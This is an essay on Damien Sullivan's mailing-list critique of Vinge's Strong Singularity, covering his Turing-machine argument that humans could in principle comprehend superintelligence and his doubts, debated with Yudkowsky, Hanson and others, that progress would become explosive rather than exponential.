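# Damien Sullivan's critique of the technological singularity

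## Vinge's singularity and Sullivan's part in the debate

The technological singularity, or Singularity, is Vernor Vinge's name for the change that would follow the creation of minds smarter than human ones. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In the 1990s his idea found a keen audience on internet mailing lists about nanotechnology, life extension and artificial intelligence. Some readers held a strong version of it, in which humans could not understand the new minds even in principle. Damien R. Sullivan, who wrote to one of these lists, disputed this Strong Singularity in a few short posts and essays between 1996 and 2005. They are informal and sometimes flippant, and he called his central thesis "very vague". But he used the theory of computation to challenge the claim of incomprehensibility, and his writings drew replies from Vinge and from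 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the claim's most energetic defender.

### Vinge's 1993 essay

The essay behind the debate, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), began as a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. It makes three claims. Each could be true without the others, though Vinge presents them together and a reader can easily accept them as one.

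One of Vinge's claims is that technology will soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways this could happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that each pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge expected this within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily for decades, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, because the computers of the day might then fall short of a brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design work that better hardware needs, and progress would level off in a golden age with no further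 advances.

Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations faster still would bring a comparable jump, and he saw no reason why they would not use this advantage to build even smarter minds in even less time. He suggested that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". When he asked what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, the only comparison he could offer was the rise of humankind.

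The Singularity owes its name and reputation to the claim that present humans can neither foresee nor understand what comes after it. Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. The claim rests on a distinction between two sorts of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be better in kind, though Vinge conceded that it was hard to say precisely what that meant. To illustrate it, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of subjective time would produce any human insight. The example shows only that speed does not turn a dog into a human. Sullivan took up the further question of whether anything stands to humans as humans stand to dogs.

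Vinge later narrowed his position in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had separated the steepness of progress ("Verticality") from unpredictability and from superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human. Vinge answered that he saw Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He then reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible within some years of further technical progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". These claims leave out speed, and "less understandable" is much weaker than "unknowable", though Vinge added that his intuition still favoured the stronger wording.

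The idea of runaway machine intelligence predates Vinge. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans in all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted Good's passage with approval but denied that the machine would be anyone's tool.

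The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put forward a better-known version of the singularity, arguing mainly from trend lines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charted the repeated doubling of computing power and other measures of technology, extended the curves, and predicted a singularity in 2045. In his known writings, Sullivan responds to Vinge and Vinge's admirers, and no comment by him on Kurzweil has been found.

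### The mailing lists and Hanson's discussion

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to push past the human limits on life span and intelligence, and much of their activity as a group took place on an open mailing list. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, introduced them to an outsider as "a group of transhuman technology advocates". The outsider had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and several members had talked of sending an invitation to join. None had done so, so Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, wrote the letter himself. He later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some years after this letter, he started a second list, SL4, for people who already thought such ideas were worth discussing. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about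 the future is.

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, and a long-standing Extropian, thought that discussion of the Singularity on such lists never stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes his remedy, which was to invite 34 people to comment in writing, have Vinge reply, and then open the discussion to everyone. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) gave the limit as 1,500 words each. Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Good were invited but did not contribute. Sullivan was one of the thirteen who did, and Vinge's replies include one paragraph to him.

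The open debate ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Ten days in, Vinge (1998) remarked in *Singularity: Vinge responds* that discussions of his work had usually spread to things quite different from what he had written about, and he restated his two points. The meaning of "strong" was also unclear. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) quoted Yudkowsky's claim that many who worked on the relevant technology were "Strong Singularitarians" and that he could think of no major one who preferred the "Soft" kind. Hanson asked whether these people all meant the same thing by "strong" and why, if so many agreed, he could find no published analysis. The question was fair, because the term could cover separate claims. That thread was about how quickly a human-level machine would become a superhuman one. Sullivan disputed the claim that the products of this transition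 would be unintelligible, which a person can reject while still expecting the transition to be very fast.

Later readers have mostly read this discussion without Sullivan's comments. A book reprinted it as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, with only eight of the thirteen commenters. The reprint left out Sullivan and Yudkowsky, who disagreed most directly over whether humans could understand what came after the singularity.

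### What survives of Sullivan's writing

Sullivan appears in this debate only as an author of posts. In 1996 he wrote to the Extropians list as "Twirlip of Greymist" but signed his messages Damien R. Sullivan. The pen name seems to be a variation on Twirlip of the Mists, a correspondent on the galactic computer network in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Sullivan knew Vinge's fiction well and often argued from it. *Re: Singularity-worship* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) came from an account called "phoenix" at the California Institute of Technology, which links the pen name to the Caltech address that later hosted his essay.

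Sullivan sent the earliest and most important of the posts, *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* (1996), on 29 November, the day after Yudkowsky's letter to the nanotechnology enthusiast. He quoted Yudkowsky's statement that the Powers, the list's word for superintelligences (from Vinge's novel), "are beyond our ability to comprehend", and replied that he had seen nothing to make this more than religious faith.

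Two days later the two men were arguing about publicity. Yudkowsky was drafting a form letter to spread the idea of the Singularity and wanted to leave out the word "Extropian", which he thought sounded cultish. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, answered that some members found the strong concept of the Singularity "more cultish than general extropianism". He also asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would be likely to react, since the stated goal was to reach a majority of the human race.

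In a follow-up under the same heading, Sullivan added a more practical worry. Even if he believed in Yudkowsky's version, he said, he might not want to spread it in this way, because the ideas people carried into a Singularity might affect who survived it. He said that everyone would die if Nazi scientists set it off, but that he might be spared, or even raised to the new level himself, if "nice" people did. The remark is half a joke, but it is hard to reconcile with an unknowable future, because it assumes that the founders' character would affect the result in a foreseeable way.

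Sullivan also wrote an essay against the Singularity, in a file called antising.html, but no copy under that file name has been found. On 22 July 1998, during an argument about whether a superintelligence could be beyond comprehension, Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, directed the list to the file in Sullivan's Caltech directory. Within two hours Sullivan (1998), in his own *Re: The Singularity*, wrote that he had forgotten about it and was "not even ashamed of it, after 2 years", which dates the essay to 1996. The comment Sullivan gave Hanson that summer is probably the same text or close to it, since it consists largely of the post of 29 November 1996, with a preface about Yudkowsky and some added paragraphs. Nobody has confirmed the match, and the essay is known only through the list posts and this comment.

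In November 2005, Sullivan posted the last substantial piece, *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005), to a Usenet group for science-fiction readers. Some of them had grown tired of the Singularity, and he asked which one they meant. He sorted the meanings from the most extreme down to what he considered the root. The most extreme is the "Technorapture", in which everyone on Earth uploads into computers within hours and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe. Below that come stories with nanotechnology, backup copies of people and no death from old age, with or without a superhuman mind. Lower still is the idea of intelligence that improves itself at a growing rate.

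Sullivan traced the Singularity to an exchange between Vinge and the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Vinge had proposed a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", in which an experiment makes a chimpanzee highly intelligent. The sequel would have given a human the same treatment, but Campbell turned it down, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could tell that story. On this reading, the Singularity began as a problem for writers, who cannot plausibly portray someone much cleverer than themselves. Sullivan took the problem seriously but denied that it shows such a person to be incomprehensible.

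No one has reported any trace of Sullivan on SL4. A Damien did post there in January 2002, to restore *Paths to the Singularity*, a lost paper by the list member Dan Clemmensen (1996), but this was Damien Broderick, the Australian author of *The Spike*, a book on the Singularity. Broderick also took part in Hanson's discussion, so the first name alone is not enough to identify Sullivan in these archives.

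### The two positions

Sullivan did not doubt that minds greater than ours could exist. His examples in July 1998 were Vinge's character Della Lu and the Minds that run the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. He called such beings "bigger and faster, but understandable", and conceded that a detailed understanding might be out of date by the time humans reached it. By 2005 he thought that parents might be selecting embryos for intelligence within a decade, and that scepticism about enhanced minds had to give way at least on that point. In his comment for Hanson he allowed that beings who think a thousand times faster than humans might swamp everyone else, though he thought this neither inevitable nor especially likely. But he rejected the idea that some kinds of thought are permanently closed to humans. He argued that many people can act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer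 that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", with the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong. The concession is honest but awkward, because a human who met a truly incomprehensible mind might be unable to tell it from one that was merely very complicated.

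Yudkowsky defended the Strong Singularity, and by 1998 he had worked out reasons for it. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998), which grew out of Hanson's discussion, he named two obstacles to human understanding. The "complexity barrier" is the existence of processes that a human brain cannot grasp. The "simplicity barrier" is the loss of the assumptions on which ordinary life rests. Most of the detail in the human world is an accident of history, and a superintelligence that rebuilt the world from nothing would have no reason to keep it. He listed Sullivan by name as a sceptic about complexity and called his use of Turing's theory "flat wrong", adding that this was far better than being "not even wrong". Yet he was less absolute than he had been at seventeen, when he told the list that the Powers were beyond comprehension. He subtitled the work "A Series of Educated Guesses" and said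 that he might even bet on superintelligences treating humanity according to a few simple rules that anyone could understand. He still held that humans could not understand how superintelligences think, because a brain can hold only so much, even with unlimited paper and patience.

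## Could humans understand a superintelligence?

People who expect engineers to build a superintelligence out of software assume that thinking is a kind of computing. Sullivan used this assumption to argue against the Strong Singularity. Most computer scientists accept that there is a limit to what any computer can compute, and that quite simple machines reach it. Sullivan thought that people reach it too, so no superintelligence could have a kind of thought that is inaccessible to them.

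### From programming languages to minds

The limit comes from the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the 1930s. It states that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite rules. The machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. Nobody can prove the thesis mathematically, because "following definite rules" is an informal idea, but none of the general methods of computing that logicians have devised since then is more powerful than Turing's.

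Sullivan took his illustration from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on logic and the mind, which describes three programming languages. In BlooP, every loop has a maximum number of repetitions, fixed before the loop starts. A BlooP program therefore always finishes within a predictable time, according to the Free Software Foundation's entry for a BlooP and FlooP interpreter. FlooP adds loops without a limit. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, including some functions that BlooP cannot, but there is no general way to tell whether a FlooP program will finish. GlooP would be able to solve the problems that FlooP cannot. Hofstadter concluded that if the Church–Turing thesis holds, "GlooP is a myth", because FlooP has no restrictions left to remove (quoted in C2 Wiki's *Bloop Floop And Gloop*).

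Sullivan used the languages to answer an argument that Yudkowsky had made from personal experience. On 2 December 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that some of his own mental abilities were impaired, that he would never match Hofstadter, and that he found the work of someone smarter than himself "almost impossible to comprehend". He extrapolated from this gap to the Powers. Sullivan replied that this was like BlooP admiring FlooP and inferring that there must be a GlooP. FlooP is more powerful than BlooP, but that is no evidence of a still more powerful language. If at least some humans are the equivalent of FlooP, the curve that Yudkowsky was extending "could plateau at some universal point". Sullivan added that he could not be sure of this and did not know enough mathematics to appreciate a proof if there was one.

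He had drawn a similar picture in his first post, again from Hofstadter. In it, a square represents all truths, and a branching tree inside the square represents everything humans have learned. A newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly explore several more layers, but Sullivan thought it would still be inside the square, where a broad-minded human with enough time could follow. He compared the gap to that between a Pentium processor and the much older 8086, or between 16 megabytes of memory and 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe such a difference existed above the human level.

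In July 1998 Sullivan wrote, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." This follows only if a person can act as a universal Turing machine, since emulation does not always work in both directions. A computer can emulate a wristwatch, for example, but not vice versa. The premise is hard to dispute, because anyone who can follow written rules with pencil and paper can do what a Turing machine does until they run out of paper or time. If a superintelligence is a computation, then a human with unlimited paper and time could work through its thoughts by hand.

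Sullivan's thesis is about comprehension, so he has to assume that people can understand whatever they can work through. He gives no argument for this. He may have noticed the gap, since on 1 December 1996 he wrote that he was leaning towards a "vague idea" of "Universal Self-Aware" Turing machines. The words "Self-Aware" matter because a pocket computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but understands nothing. He did not develop the idea in these exchanges, though he thought it removed the philosophical point of the Singularity and some of the practical point.

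### The exchange of December 1996

In his first reply to the thesis, on 30 November, Yudkowsky addressed what sort of understanding Sullivan meant. He asked whether someone with no visual cortex and no memory of what seeing was like could comprehend an Escher picture. Yudkowsky thought so, "but only intellectually", as a problem about which parts can fit together. Similarly, he thought a human with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to reach a "distant causal comprehension" of something a Power had invented offhand. He also said he had a "totally irrefutable answer", but that it was too early to give it.

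By 3 December the argument had moved to a thread called "Singularity-worship", where Yudkowsky set out a theory that defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the gap between the inventable and the comprehensible to the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, multiplying two large primes to check an answer is easy, but finding them from their product seems to be hard. Sullivan had already thanked Yudkowsky for the terms and used them to say that the Powers would be vastly better at inventing things but no better at comprehending them.

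Yudkowsky's theory also included the "Perceptual Transcend", a jump that makes everything a mind could previously understand obvious in retrospect, and everything it could previously invent simply obvious. One generation's complicated ideas become the next generation's basic concepts. After one such jump, a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought enough computing power could bring this about by brute force, but left open whether anyone could also invent qualitatively new kinds of thought. He concluded that human brains could simulate the Powers' basic concepts only "through billions of years of labor", and that Turing-equivalence was therefore "practically irrelevant".

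Sullivan replied on 9 December, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He argued that a dog that runs for a billion years will still not have reached human thought, whereas Yudkowsky had just allowed that a human who worked for billions of years could simulate a Power. Sullivan's contention was that humans could do so at all. He reminded Yudkowsky that he was challenging only the "super-strong Singularity" and had already described an event that he would call a Singularity. In that scenario, someone turns the Earth into "gray goo", organises the goo into a new brain and uses it to solve a game of the computer card game FreeCell, and everyone can understand what has happened.

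Sullivan was right on the point of principle, but this weakened his argument. In the same message he remarked that humans could also invent whatever the Powers invent, except that it would take even longer. This is true if time is unlimited, because a blind search through every possible design would eventually find the right one. But then the distinction between inventing and comprehending, which he had gladly adopted, no longer separates humans from Powers. He had distinguished the two by saying that humans could not invent certain things in "practical time" but could understand them "at least in theory at worst". This put a time limit on invention but not on comprehension. If he had applied a limit to both, humans might have fallen behind in comprehension as well.

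A person can also know exactly how a process works without knowing what it will do. Later that month, Clark (1996), in *Singularity Worship*, answered another list member, who had said that he could follow a computer's arithmetic transistor by transistor. Clark described a program that anyone could write in five minutes. It looks for an even number greater than 4 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Each step is easy to follow, yet in 1996 nobody knew whether the program would ever stop, and Turing had proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Turing's proof applies to the Powers' computers as well, so this limit does not favour them.

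### Prediction and understanding

When the argument resumed in July 1998, Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, pointed out that insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are tiny infectious strands of RNA. He found it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could surpass the "bipedal ape" by a similar margin. He also doubted that he could meaningfully understand a superintelligence, because if he could, either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. This argument makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of superintelligence, so it cannot show that any machine people might build would be incomprehensible. Leitl was more convincing when he described the Singularity as a prediction horizon. He said that people living before it could not tell whether the new minds would seem magical.

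Sullivan accepted the prediction horizon but denied that it was unusual, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. He thought Vinge was worried about being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Science-fiction writers can work while being wrong about the future, but not if they cannot imagine one. Sullivan thought that he and Hanson could name some conditions that any future would have to meet, and could imagine many futures that met them. Whatever happened would "very likely be explainable to us", even if the explanation came late. He compared a human studying a superintelligence to an old 8086 processor trying to break codes that a far newer chip changes every day. In 2005 he called it a "common conflation" to assume that what is hard to predict is impossible to understand.

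The distinction is sound, and Sullivan gave a good example of it in 1996. Someone had said that a human from a few thousand years ago could not understand modern society. Sullivan agreed that many adults from that time would be terribly confused, but said that a child from then, raised today, would presumably be no different from other children. The ancients had the ability to understand but lacked the background. But all such examples compare humans with other humans, and Vinge thought they failed for that reason. In one of the posts that Hanson selected from the Extropians email list (1998), Vinge wrote that "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could cope with past horizons, but that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

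Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought that people drew the wrong lesson from comparisons with animals. Insects probably understand nothing, but Finney said that they do have a working model of the world. A butterfly's instincts lead it to flowers and away from predators and humans. Humans are large and sometimes try to catch butterflies, so this picture of humanity is accurate for the butterfly's purposes. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do well enough around people to be a nuisance. Finney argued that humans might likewise be able to draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans would behave, without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

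Finney chose successful insects as his examples, and even a cockroach's model of humans is of little use against a new insecticide. His argument also supports Sullivan less directly than it seems to, because Finney expected people to predict a little of what a superintelligence did without ever understanding it, while Sullivan expected them to understand it afterwards without having predicted it. Both give reason to doubt that the future is completely unknowable, but only Sullivan's claim contradicts the view that superhuman thought is beyond human comprehension.

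### Quantum computers

The physicist Michael Nielsen, then at the University of New Mexico, read Sullivan's essay that July and objected that it ignored the physical resources that computation requires. All universal Turing machines can compute the same functions, but Nielsen pointed out that different kinds of computer may need very different resources to do so. For example, he thought there was a "plausible though not watertight" case that an ordinary computer would need more resources than the observed universe contains to simulate a quantum computer with a few hundred quantum bits, or qubits.

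An ordinary register of 300 bits holds one string of zeros and ones at a time, but describing the general state of 300 qubits requires a separate number, called an amplitude, for every possible string. There are 2^300 such strings, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a machine that stored one amplitude on each atom would need about twenty billion times that many. Some quantum states have much shorter descriptions, and a program can save memory by adding up contributions one after another, but in general the calculation then takes impossibly long. In 1998 nobody had proved that no cleverer shortcut existed, which is why Nielsen was cautious.

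None of this conflicts with the Church–Turing thesis, because a Turing machine with unlimited tape and time can compute whatever a quantum computer can. Nielsen's objection holds only if "in principle" means what is possible in this universe, as he thought it should. He argued that a human brain is in effect a classical computer, so physics may allow thought processes that people could never follow in detail.

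Hanson then asked whether this was the relevant sense of "incomprehensible", given that researchers such as Nielsen were already learning so much about quantum computers without having one. Nielsen answered that it was not, though he still held that his example refuted Sullivan's thesis. He then cited Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers. Physicists believed that no classical device, including the human brain, could efficiently follow its operations in detail, yet a human had devised it and proved that it works. Nielsen hoped for a similarly general theory of superintelligence, like thermodynamics, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules.

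Sullivan reasoned that humans can understand any mind because they can simulate it. Shor's method poses a problem for this argument but gives some support to its conclusion. Shor understood a process that no human could feasibly simulate, because he found a short explanation of why it works. People may therefore be able to understand a good deal about a superintelligence without emulating it, provided that its thoughts have short explanations too.

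### Simulating without understanding

Yudkowsky also disputed this step, arguing that a person could simulate a mind without understanding it. In *Singularity Analysis* he imagined a process that no Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 states can carry out. A machine's states are the internal conditions listed in its table of instructions, so their number roughly measures the length of its program. Yudkowsky granted that a human with endless paper and time could run this machine by hand. But he thought the brain, with only about 10^14 synapses, could never represent the behaviour of the whole machine, and would understand the program no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they belong to.

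Yudkowsky's comparison is loose, because states and synapses are different things, but his objection still holds if one counts bits instead. The instructions for a two-symbol machine with 10^18 states take up something like 10^20 bits. Even at ten bits per synapse, a brain would hold only about 10^15, which is too few by a factor of around a hundred thousand. This shows that running a program is different from having it in mind. It does not make Sullivan "flat wrong" about computability, since Yudkowsky himself granted that the human could run the machine.

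Yudkowsky doubted that a real superintelligence would deal in quintillions of states, and he also made an argument that does not depend on size. He said that understanding something takes specific mental processes in addition to a representation of it. A short program could be so dense that people could read every line without grasping what it did as a whole. They might also fail to understand a model with "only a few dozen components" if the components interacted in too many ways at once. If he simulated all of someone's neurons by hand, he said, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he imagines a woman named Carol who carries out the operations of a superintelligence that is having fun. Carol is bored and does not see the higher levels of what she is computing.

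Sullivan had already conceded part of this. His first post allowed for "ideas we don't have the memory to hold the parts of", and in 1998 he wrote that humans can compute anything "unless we run out of memory". He regarded such limits as differences of degree, but a hundred-thousand-fold shortfall is no easier to overcome for being a difference of degree. Paper can store the parts of an idea, but someone still has to hold enough of them in mind at once to see how they fit together.

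Sullivan's best reply to the comparisons with animals came in 2005, when people were still saying that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to dogs. He answered that dogs don't understand each other well either, in the sense that people mean. His next sentence is missing a "not", but he clearly means that dogs fail to understand humans because dogs are not complex enough to understand anything, not because humans are too complex. Understanding would then begin at a threshold that humans have passed and dogs have not, so a dog's failure to understand humans would not be evidence of how well humans could understand a higher mind.

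This is a good answer to a careless analogy, but Sullivan's threshold, Turing-completeness (the ability to carry out any computation), seems to be the wrong one. Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that someone might train a dog to move a Turing machine's tokens. With enough tokens and time, the dog would meet this threshold just as a human with a pencil does, but it would understand nothing. People must need something more than Turing-completeness to understand each other, and Sullivan had no argument that a superintelligence couldn't have more of it than humans do.

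Sullivan's argument establishes that, if thinking is computation, a human with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a superintelligence could. That rules out the Strong Singularity as Sullivan had understood it, with Powers whose thoughts no human could simulate even with those resources. It does not follow that an actual person, with an ordinary memory and lifespan, could understand what a superintelligence was thinking.

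People can sometimes understand what a machine was the first to invent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. One problem is finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM), and the other is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The case could serve as an example of Sullivan's distinction between the inventable and the comprehensible. But the model was answering a question that humans had posed, in mathematics that experts already shared, and a mind far beyond the human level might not work on human questions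 or use mathematics that experts know.

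## Would progress become explosive?

Even if people could understand a superintelligence in principle, it might improve too fast for them to keep up. Sullivan doubted this too, though less confidently, and for reasons that do not depend on his argument from Turing machines. His doubts concern the difference between exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last, and explosive growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

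### The computing-power argument

On 18 September 1998 Hanson told the list that the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth was on Yudkowsky's web page *Staring into the Singularity*. Hanson's post, which he later included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), quotes the argument at length. Yudkowsky started from the fact that human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. At that rate he expected computers to match human brains around 2035. If a group of these computers then took over the research, they would take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they would do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. Six months later, Yudkowsky wrote, "the computing power goes to infinity."

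The intervals are 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which add up to four. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times faster than at the start, and only about a day and a half remains. With a constant doubling time of two years, ten doublings would take twenty years, and the speed would never become infinite. No real machine can be infinitely fast, so at least one of the assumptions has to fail before the four years end. Yudkowsky still called the projection "fairly pessimistic", because it allowed for faster minds but not better ones.

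Every doubling in this scenario takes the same amount of work, two years of thinking by a group of human-equivalent researchers. If the work doubled each time instead, the researchers would need two, four and eight subjective years for the first three doublings, but they would be running at one, two and four times human speed. So each doubling would take two calendar years, and the growth would be only exponential.

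### Sullivan's doubts

Yudkowsky had put a version of this argument at the top of the outline for his form letter in November 1996 because it was easy to understand and caught people's attention. Sullivan replied on 1 December that it was also the easiest to doubt as a prediction. He recalled that "Eugene", presumably Leitl, had challenged the measure of "power" the argument relied on. He preferred the next argument in the outline, that intelligence could amplify itself recursively, but warned that not everyone on the list accepted that any amplification had happened yet.

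The doubt about measurement is serious because a computer that runs a thousand times faster does not necessarily solve a thousand times as many problems. Hanson made a similar point in 1998, when Yudkowsky spoke of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson said that machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, so it was unclear what the figure meant. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn.

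Sullivan's main objection was to Yudkowsky's description of the historical rate of doubling as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used programs to lay out chips and simulate them before they were built, so each generation of chips helped them design a faster one. Sullivan doubted that anyone could build then-current chips within two years without their predecessors. He thought it might be impossible if a design like the Pentium Pro's was too much for a human to keep track of, even on paper.

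He also thought it misleading to compare the world's computing power with the total of human thought, as Yudkowsky had. Most human thought goes into seeing, hearing, talking and "surviving office politics", and very little goes into chip design. Sullivan suggested comparing the power of the chips on an Intel engineer's desk with the amount of thought the engineer could actually give to a design, though he did not know how to make this comparison. By that measure, computers would have become important to their own improvement long before their total power exceeded that of human thought.

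If Sullivan was right, the steady doubling already included a good deal of feedback. The tools improved with every generation of chips, yet the doubling time stayed roughly the same, which suggests that each doubling was harder than the last. He agreed that machines would take over more of the work, but asked whether the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential", and answered, "I don't see why." Someone who accepts this can still extend the exponential trend, as Kurzweil later did.

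The weak point is that the feedback was only partial. In what Sullivan called a "crude model", an unaided brain thinks up ideas, evaluates them and remembers them. People can use paper for much of the remembering and computers for much of the evaluating, which frees the brain to think up ideas. Suppose an engineer spends half their time thinking up ideas and half evaluating them. Even an infinitely fast computer that only evaluates ideas could then at most halve the total time. Machines that also thought up the ideas would remove this limit, so steady growth while humans did that part is weak evidence about what would happen once machines did it. However, a faster mind would not automatically speed up factories or physical tests.

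In 2005 Sullivan added a reason why improvement might remain slow even without human involvement. Smarter beings are probably also more complex, so they "may need all their enhanced brains to accomplish a similar increase". A mind twice as intelligent would then face a task twice as hard and take just as long to finish it.

Sullivan gave no equations, but a simple model can illustrate what must be true for his objection to hold. In this model, the rate of improvement equals intelligence divided by difficulty, where difficulty is the work needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The first doubling is assumed to take two years, and the pace after that depends on how difficulty changes as intelligence grows.

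| Difficulty of one more unit | Work for each doubling | Time for the first three doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Four times the last | 2, 4 and 8 years | Linear |
| Stays the same | Twice the last | 2, 2 and 2 years | Exponential |
| Halves when intelligence doubles | Same as the last | 2, 1 and ½ years | Explosive |

Sullivan's 2005 objection corresponds to linear growth, and Yudkowsky's scenario to explosive growth. But growth in this model can be explosive even if each doubling of intelligence takes more work than the last. If the work rises by half each time, each interval is three-quarters as long as the one before (2 years, 1½, 1⅛ and so on), and together they add up to eight years. Sullivan's objection rules out an explosion only if the work at least doubles with each doubling of intelligence. He gave a plausible reason for the work to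 rise, but no evidence that it would rise that fast.

### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Hanson tested the argument against the history of hardware. He was unsure whose computing power was supposed to set the doubling time, and saw problems with both readings he could think of. If it was humanity's total computing power, brains included, then doubling times should have shortened as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shortened to match. If it was only the computing power devoted to hardware research, then doubling times should have shortened as more people entered the field. Hanson believed that over half a century they had not, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that putting crowds of people onto computer research in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers the following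 year would halve the doubling time.

These objections fit well with Sullivan's, since Hanson had seen the number of researchers grow, and Sullivan had seen tools improve, without progress accelerating to match. Hanson had already told Finney that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their current rate, the economy might double every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would have been extraordinarily fast compared with the world economy at the time, which took around twenty years to double, but the growth would still have been exponential.

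Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that afternoon. He said the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a technical argument for it. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that artificial minds would have exactly human abilities. But he defended the scenario as a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that the human rate of progress is no longer a guide once machines can affect the speed of research.

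Hanson answered that his and Sullivan's critiques suggested the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, so Yudkowsky had to defend it before using it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because an estimate that leaves out some sources of speed is not cautious if it also leaves out the rising difficulty of the work. Yudkowsky refused to provide growth equations. He said they had never successfully predicted the course of the human race, and that a graph made from past trends would be "a statistical lie". Six days later he called the argument from computing power "fundamentally worthless" and said his real analysis held computing power fixed.

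In that message he also said that sufficient intelligence could build nanotechnology, which could turn the planet into a computer, and that this was "explosive growth" by his standards. That would be one huge jump rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so Sullivan could have accepted it and still asked why growth would be more than exponential. No reply from Yudkowsky to the chip-design argument has been found.

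Yudkowsky's preferred analysis is in *Singularity Analysis*, his reply to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself, in terms of its intelligence, its power (the computing power available to it) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from that power). A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. If each gain leads to a much smaller one, the program stalls at a "bottleneck". Beyond a "Transcend Point", each gain leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

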